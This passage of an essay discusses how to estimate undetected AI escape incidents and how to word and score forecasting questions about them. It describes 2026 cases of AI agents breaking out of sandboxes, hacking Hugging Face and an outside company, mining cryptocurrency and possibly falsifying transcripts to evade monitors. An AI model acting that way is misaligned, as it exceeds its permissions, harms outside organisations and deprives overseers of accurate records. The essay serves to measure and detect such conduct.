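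A survey could still measure what share of the incidents people notice go unreported, which is one of the unknowns behind the Observatory's counts. Researchers could ask a random sample of agent users whether an agent had overstepped its instructions and whether they had told anyone. They could put similar questions to engineers at AI companies in an anonymous survey. In such a survey in June 2026, an OpenAI employee could have mentioned the message board and the internet access that a team had seen in May and that the company did not acknowledge until August.

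The second source must not rely on anyone's memory if it is to find escapes that nobody noticed. For example, investigators could compare the escapes that the developer found in its transcripts with a cloud provider's log of connections leaving the test machines. The log might expose an agent that had falsified its transcript, unless the agent had also tampered with the log. It would not help find an agent that used a permitted connection and whose traffic looked normal.

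The best source may depend on the kind of event. For England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics prefers its crime survey for long-term trends in theft and fraud, but police data for homicide and robbery. Similarly, a developer's transcripts may be the best record of how an agent escaped, while outside records may be the best evidence of what it did on someone else's machine.

### How long human intruders stay

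Companies that suffer a computer break-in often do not know about it for weeks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's incident investigations in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The organisation noticed the first signs itself in 52% of cases, an outsider told it in 34%, and the attackers told it in the rest.

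Suppose investigators find 50 intrusions with a median delay of 14 days. They would report the same median whether they had missed another 50 intrusions or another 950. Even a precise measurement of the delay among detected intrusions therefore doesn't show how many they missed.

A longer median can also result from better detection, because the median goes up when investigators start finding old intrusions that they used to miss. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, both of which tend to stay hidden for a long time. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it tracked in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. That increase may mean that more spies broke in or that investigators found more of those who did.

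The distribution of delays is more useful for correcting recent counts. Suppose that 60% of the escapes people eventually find come to light within two months. If people know of six escapes that happened two months ago, they should expect the total to reach about ten:

eventual count = known count / share found by that age

This adds the escapes that people will find later, but not the ones they will never find. It also assumes that people discover escapes at a steady pace. That has not been true so far, since Anthropic found its first three incidents together when it searched its logs in July. If it had searched in May, the delays would have been shorter and the June incident would not have been included. The delays mostly reflect when somebody decided to look, so they would be more informative if developers searched on a regular schedule, such as once a month.

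The share of break-ins that outsiders notice first can't easily be applied to AI escapes. An outsider who notices an ordinary break-in only has to tell the victim, but after an AI escape somebody also has to work out whose AI it was and tell the developer. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days but could not say where it came from. A developer that waits for outsiders to report its escapes will probably hear about a smaller share than Mandiant's 34% suggests.

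Long delays also lead to lost evidence. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them hidden access, stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators could no longer establish how the intruders had first got in. In August, Anthropic found its January break-in because it still had a transcript at least six months old. Under a 90-day policy, it would have deleted that transcript months earlier and might also have lost the oldest of the transcripts it found in July.

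### Conditions for estimating a hidden share

To estimate what a record misses, researchers need a group in which they can count nearly all the cases, and a good reason to think the group resembles the rest. The former Andersen clients roughly met both conditions, and so do the households in a crime survey, at least for crimes that victims notice. Mandiant's cases don't, because they are all intrusions that somebody found.

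The researchers also need enough cases to estimate this precisely. With 168 restatements, a standard approximation gives a range of 24% to 47% for the share that people normally catch. With only the 21 frauds that auditors exposed, about 7 among former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere, the range is 12% to 73%. If a developer found three escapes in one group of runs and one in another, the true ratio could be almost ten times higher or lower than the observed ratio. At the rate in Anthropic's July search, finding even 20 incidents would take about 940,000 comparable runs.

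Collecting that many cases takes time, and AI systems change in the meantime. Dyck and colleagues applied a share measured in 2001–2003 to eight years of fraud data by assuming that auditing had not changed much. Anthropic has added real-time monitors since July, and its latest Mythos model is much less likely than Mythos 5 to use material from outside a weak sandbox. A detection rate for the first half of 2026 would apply to models and monitoring that the company has already replaced. Pooling cases from several models and years would give a more precise estimate, but one that might not be accurate for any of them.

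Controlled tests can avoid both problems because they can quickly produce many cases with the current model. In Anthropic's Siren test, recent models reached outside the sandbox in several hundred scenarios each. Anthropic could run its ordinary monitoring on the test transcripts, without labelling the ones in which the model reached outside, and publish the share of those that it flagged. Unlike staged transcripts, these would contain the model's own choices and the reasons it gave. The detection rate would apply to agents that take nearby bait, mostly without hiding it, and would probably be too high for an agent trying to avoid detection.

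## Forecasting questions about attempts, outcomes and discoveries

The answer to a forecasting question can also depend on detection. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects probabilities from its users, publishes a combined forecast and scores each user after a staff member rules on the question. A question about AI escapes can resolve based on what AI systems attempt, what they achieve, or what people discover, and the same events can lead to a Yes or a No depending on which basis is used.

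### What a question can count

Attempts are frequent and happen long before anyone is hurt, so a question about them can resolve within weeks. But they are hard to count. Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of its malicious package during a single run, which could count as one attempt, three, or hundreds if every step towards the upload is included. Any count also leaves out attempts that no monitoring recorded.

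People care about outcomes, but these can be hard to verify. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident…* asks whether such an incident will cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026. Traders on the site, who mostly use play money, have put the chance at 25%. The question requires a "credible, documented" incident, so it would resolve No if nobody traced the damage to an AI system. The worst outcomes are even harder to verify, because a successful escape may stay hidden and a catastrophe may leave nobody to resolve the question.

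Questions about discoveries are the easiest to settle. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) had a deadline of the end of 2024. Its 29 forecasters gave a combined probability of 5%, and it resolved No. Because the question was about reports, No would still be correct if an AI had broken in secretly. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* is about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face will be confirmed to have copied any of OpenAI's model weights. Forecasters gave it 7%. A No could mean that the weights never left OpenAI or that nobody could prove they did.

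Some questions combine all of these. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down…* resolves Yes if credible sources report that developers tried to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for instance by taking control of a bank account. For a Yes, the system has to misbehave, its developers have to notice and act, and somebody has to report it. If a system seeks power but hides it well, the question is more likely to resolve No. The question comes from a study in which experts rated it among the most informative, and it may well be informative about how developers respond, but it is a poor measure of how often AI systems seek power.

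### One deadline, three rulings

Suppose a platform opened this question on 1 January 2026: by 30 June 2026, will an AI system have entered an outside organisation's computers without authorisation?

The true answer is Yes, because one Claude model broke into an outsider's system in January and another attacked a real company in April or later. But Anthropic did not disclose the attack on the company until 30 July, or the January break-in until September. A moderator ruling on 1 July would have needed some other public case to answer Yes.

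If the question was loosely worded, an earlier disclosure might have been enough to resolve it as Yes. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against outside organisations. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quotes the company calling it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The attackers tricked Claude by giving it the role of a defensive security assistant. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers a major AI-led cyberattack* reports that Claude then did most of the work with only a few moments of human direction. If the question covers any break-in carried out by an AI system at any time before the deadline, the answer was already Yes when the question opened. To avoid this, the question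 has to exclude attacks that people directed and events before the opening date.

With those exclusions, none of the best-known disclosures before the deadline would have resolved the question. The Claude Mythos model that escaped in April had been instructed to. BetaKit's *An OpenAI model hacks Hugging Face* adds that the model posted about its success on public websites without being asked, but that isn't a break-in. The Alibaba agent mined cryptocurrency on its own developer's machines. OpenAI didn't announce until July that its model had escaped to GitHub, and Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the model didn't hack into any other company then. Somebody may have posted a qualifying case on social media, but a moderator would hesitate to resolve the question based on a screenshot.

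The table shows how the same half-year comes out on each basis, if the question about attempts counts only real targets.

| Basis | Question | Ruling on 1 July | Ruling on 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Did an AI system try to get into an outside organisation's computers between January and June? | Probably No | Yes |
| Outcomes | Did one get in between January and June? | No | Yes |
| Discoveries | Did anyone publicly report by 30 June that one had got in? | No | No |

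The question about attempts is no better here than the one about outcomes, because the evidence for both was in the same unread transcripts. If attempts in experiments also counted, it would resolve Yes almost at once, since agents in many tests attempt prohibited actions in most of their runs. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs an AI agent to favour questions with "high entropy", meaning that the answer is not almost certain in advance and two good forecasters could differ widely. A question about the attempt rate would meet this standard better than one about whether any attempt will happen.

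The answer to the question about discoveries is stable, but it depends on when people decided to search. If Anthropic had done its July review in May, the April incident could have become public before the deadline, and the answer would have been Yes without any AI system behaving differently.

Even now, two careful moderators could disagree about the outcome. Anthropic's models had instructions to break into a computer, though not a real company's, so it is debatable whether they acted "independently". Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is clearer on this point because it covers a system "acting without direct human intent to cause a major breach". But it also requires the system to be deployed, and every incident Anthropic found happened in a test, so a strict moderator could exclude them all.

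Questions about dates have the same problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025) opened in May, and its forecasters at one point expected the event in July 2028, with a middle range from January 2027 to May 2030. The January break-in would put the answer a year before the start of that range. A later search of old transcripts could only move the date earlier, and finding a case from before the question opened might void it. Metaculus once resolved a question about a Facebook feature as ambiguous because the question's author didn't know that Facebook had already introduced it.

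### What the scores reward

Many forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the 30 June question a 70% chance scores 0.49 (0.7²) if it resolves No, but would have scored 0.09 (0.3²) under the true answer, Yes. Someone who said 10% scores 0.01 instead of 0.81, so resolving the question No reverses their ranking.

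The forecaster who said 10% may simply have understood the rules. If a platform treats an absence of evidence as a No, the forecast that earns the best expected score is:

forecast = chance that the event happens × chance that people know of it by the ruling, if it happens

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an AI system will break into some organisation but thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will hear of it in time. She should enter 9%, which gives her an expected score of 0.08, rather than 90%, which gives her 0.74 (lower is better). Readers who see 9% on the platform will probably conclude that she considers a break-in unlikely. They can't recover her real opinion from the number, because someone who thinks break-ins are rare but always become public could also enter 9%.

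Forecasters who want good scores therefore learn to predict whether incidents will become public. In June 2026, the most useful thing to know when forecasting the 30 June question would have been whether a large developer was about to search its logs. An employee who knew of an unpublished incident would also have known how likely her company was to announce it.

For example, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, disagreed about whether Thailand had struck Cambodia before a deadline that had already passed. According to Polymarket Guide's *The Aftermath*, the price of a Yes share rose from 12 cents to 80, and later to 99, after a trader circulated a press release from the Thai government. The strike had already either happened or not, so the price moved because traders changed their expectations about which evidence would count. Polymarket Guide's *The Issue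 With War Markets* says that such a market "becomes a debate over interpretation, not prediction".

Counting detected attempts instead of all attempts can also make careful developers look bad. Suppose one company's agents make 1,000 escape attempts and its monitors catch 5% of them, while another company's agents make 500 and its monitors catch 60%. The first company will record 50 attempts and the second will record 300. In a forecasting question about which company will report more attempts, the second will look six times worse, even though its agents behave better and its monitors catch more. If customers or regulators start to rely on such counts, a company can make itself look safer by monitoring less.

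Weak monitoring also helps a company on outcome questions, because a question resolves No if nobody notices the outcome. For example, a moderator ruling on the evening of 15 July would have answered No to a question about break-ins by that date, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not announce the intrusion until the next day.

Better detection can also lower an outcome count by stopping attacks early. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* does not count a security vulnerability that someone detects and fixes before it does any damage. This rule is sensible for measuring harm, but harm could fall because detection got faster, even if AI systems made just as many attempts.

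### Better wording and what it costs

Question writers can set separate dates for the event and its discovery. The 30 June question could have asked whether a break-in took place between 1 January and 30 June 2026, and been resolved on 31 December 2026 using the evidence public by then. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights…* has a similar rule, requiring that the theft happen after the question opens and that a developer disclose it before 2027. Using two dates leaves more room for dispute, because someone must establish when the event happened. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), for example, is dated 25 July but describes an intrusion from 11 to 13 July.

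A later ruling date allows more hidden events to be counted. Moving it from 1 July to 31 July would have been just enough to include the April incident, and moving it to the end of September would also have included the January one. Metaculus can change a ruling after the fact, but its rules mainly cover rulings that were wrong on the information available at the time. A No on 1 July was right on that information, so writing a second ruling into the question is safer. Polymarket Guide's *Additional Clauses* explains that some Polymarket questions, such as those on an earthquake's magnitude, wait until data are final. This is harder to do for AI escapes because seismologists finish revising magnitudes, while nobody can say when the last hidden escape of 2026 will come to light.

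Waiting longer to resolve a question delays feedback to forecasters. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported…* (2023) stopped taking forecasts in June 2023 and is scheduled to resolve in January 2027. Its forecasters' median date for the first report of significant harm was May 2024. They may have to wait three and a half years to learn how accurate they were, which is too long to help them improve.

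Leaving a question open indefinitely creates a different bias, toward Yes. After the Cambodia dispute, Polymarket added a clause that let similar markets stay open while the facts were uncertain, but set no end date. Somebody would eventually confirm a strike that had happened, but if there had been no strike, journalists would move on without publishing anything that could resolve the market to No. A question about hidden escapes needs a fixed ruling date for the same reason.

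The traders in that dispute also had to settle whether late evidence counted. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes how the company announced, one hour before voting on the result began, that it would count. Most participants came to accept this, though some still objected to evidence that appeared after somebody had proposed a ruling. Question writers can easily include such a rule from the start.

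As events become more common, the answer to a yes-or-no question depends less on how often each one is detected. If ten break-ins happen in a year and each independently has a 20% chance of becoming public before the platform rules on the question, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The platform will probably reach the right answer, but readers can't infer from a Yes even roughly how many break-ins there were.

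A rate per run, measured by a fixed search, is more informative. Forecasters could predict how many break-ins a named team will find in 100,000 hacking tests, chosen at random from a stated half-year and reviewed under published rules. Because the search stays the same, a change in the result is better evidence of a change in the agents. But somebody has to do the search, and the developer has to allow it. Under *Question Writing*, Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. At the rate in Anthropic's July search, 100,000 runs would also contain few incidents, about two on average, with a 12% chance of none. A fixed search also becomes outdated as agents find new ways out. Whoever improves it has to run the old and new versions together for a while, or the series will jump for reasons unrelated to the agents.

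Platforms can also pair a question about attempts with one about detection. Forecasters could predict how many escape attempts reviewers will find in a random sample of runs, and what share of those attempts the company's ordinary monitoring had already flagged. Better monitoring would then raise the second number without making the company's agents look worse. This takes twice as many forecasts and still depends on how good the reviewers are.

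Metaculus's conditional pairs could separate the search from its result. Each pair asks for the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not, and the platform cancels whichever half does not apply. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a developer will report a break-in if it publishes a log review by December. But developers may search because they already suspect something, or publish because of what they found. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with COVID-19 mask mandates. A forecaster might expect more deaths if the government imposes a mandate, even if she thinks masks work, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. A high forecast for developers that publish reviews would therefore not show what a review would find at other developers.

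The easiest change is to replace "No" with "no qualifying event found". Readers would then know that the ruling was based on a lack of reports, which is better evidence that no escape happened when detection is good. The new label doesn't affect anyone's score, though, so forecasters would still have a reason to predict whether an escape will become public rather than whether one will happen.

If forecasts go unscored whenever nobody has found an event, Yes is the only result that counts, and every forecaster should enter 100%. Metaculus warns against questions of this kind, whose only realistic results are Yes and cancellation. It accepts questions with a milder imbalance, where a high burden of proof or the need for a lot of research makes No more likely, if there is a clear way to reach either answer. For escapes, the rules could allow a No only after a named search has taken place and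 cancel the question otherwise. The forecast would then be about what the search will find if it happens, which is close to what most readers want to know.

Some questions need a judge who can see private evidence. For questions it ranks in the top 1% by importance, Metaculus appoints a resolution council of one or more people who decide how the question resolves. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a similar council for AI questions that have no clear source of evidence. Council members who had signed confidentiality agreements could read transcripts that the public can't. Forecasters would have to trust a ruling without seeing all the reasons for it. The council also could not rule on an escape that left no record.

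### When no ruling is possible

Some forecasting questions can never be settled reliably, such as how many AI escapes in 2026 nobody ever noticed, or whether an AI system will cause human extinction. Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions like these. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for forecasting existential risk.

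The hope is that people who must guess what other careful people will say, without talking to them, will settle on the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

But people can converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. If two of them choose the same number, the third does best by choosing it too, so all three answers are stable. Zero and 100 million stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that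 somebody in the group always does the serious work, and if everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer.

A second model in the paper shows more exactly what the method needs. A forecaster who submits *f* gets a payoff of:

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − C(*e*)

Here θ is the true value, *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and C(*e*) is the burden of her effort *e*. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her best guesses at the truth and at the others' forecasts. In the model, each forecaster's research gives her an independent estimate that is right on average, so that estimate is her best guess at both, and she reports it. A larger prize makes her work harder, which makes her estimate more precise.

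The conclusion depends on the assumption that the estimates are right on average. Suppose AI systems broke into 200 organisations in a year, but the public record would lead any careful reader to guess about 20. One group's median might be 20 and the other's 21. The forecasters would score very well because their medians nearly match, even though both are too low by about a factor of ten. Their agreement would not be evidence that the record is complete, because both groups relied on the same record.

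Private information is also a problem, because a forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't should ignore it, as it won't affect the other group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a one in 10,000 chance of having seen an unpublished transcript, the chance that none of them has is 99.5%. So an engineer who knew about a hidden escape would do best to forecast as if she didn't. Karger and colleagues also discuss forecasters who make too little effort, collude with a friend in the other group, or expect the others to be biased. Good recruitment and anonymity would probably help more with those problems.

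The experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging but covers easier questions. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to predict things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather a few weeks ahead. On their main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.52 for people under reciprocal scoring, −0.53 for people scored against the real results and −0.34 for people who expected no score. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of predictions, people scored against the real results did slightly better than those under reciprocal scoring, at −0.61 against −0.51.

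*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out a weakness in this experiment. Participants under reciprocal scoring had to predict the forecasts of a panel of elite forecasters, so they had more reason to be truthful than if they had been predicting people like themselves. The panel was also competing for a prize based on the real results. In a full reciprocal tournament, neither group is rewarded for matching real results. Karger and colleagues ran such a tournament, in which two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how different policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the government did not adopt, so the exercise could not show directly whether the estimates were right.

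Reciprocal scoring can produce careful guesses about hidden escapes when no better method is available. Organisers could test it by including some questions that they will later answer by searching logs, without telling forecasters which ones. If the groups' forecasts matched each other but not the search results, readers would know to distrust the groups' agreement on the other questions.

### Which basis suits which purpose

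The best argument for asking about attempts is that it gives people time to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes weeks of missed warnings at OpenAI, during which a question about outside break-ins would have shown nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the 2026 incidents to a list of risk indicators and classes the Mythos 5 case as unauthorised acquisition of resources. Such indicators are most useful before the serious damage occurs.

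Attempts also happen often enough to measure change. If an old model attempts an escape in 30% of test runs, a developer would usually need about 120 runs of each model to detect that a new one does so half as often. If the developer counted only break-ins, at the rate in Anthropic's July search, it would need about 2.2 million runs of each to detect a halving. Attempts are therefore the better basis for comparing models, testing new instructions and deciding whether a system is ready for release. This holds only if every model faces the same scenarios and the experimenters record everything, and public totals of reported attempts meet neither condition.

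The strongest argument for forecasting outcomes is that the attempt rate can change while the danger stays the same. Agents that constantly try to escape through a strong boundary may do less harm than agents that try once a year and always succeed. A developer could also train its models until they stopped making attempts in the standard test, yet learn little about what they would do elsewhere. Insurers setting premiums and governments deciding how much to spend on prevention both need estimates of losses.

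Outcome questions work best when the outcome is hard to hide. People would very probably notice $100 million of damage, though they might blame a human or a software fault, so a No on Manifold's damage question would be stronger evidence that the event didn't happen than a No on a question about quiet intrusions. But a high threshold leaves out the outcomes that might matter most later, such as a model that copies itself to a rented server and does nothing else for a year, causing almost no damage.

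Discovery questions are useful for predicting how people will react. Legislators, investors and rival developers can respond only to events they have heard about. Hardly anyone reacted when OpenAI's agents misused login tokens on Hugging Face's site in May, because hardly anyone knew about it. OpenAI's announcement in July, rather than the attack itself, prompted Anthropic to search its logs. So anyone predicting in early July whether developers would start to search their logs needed to forecast the announcement.
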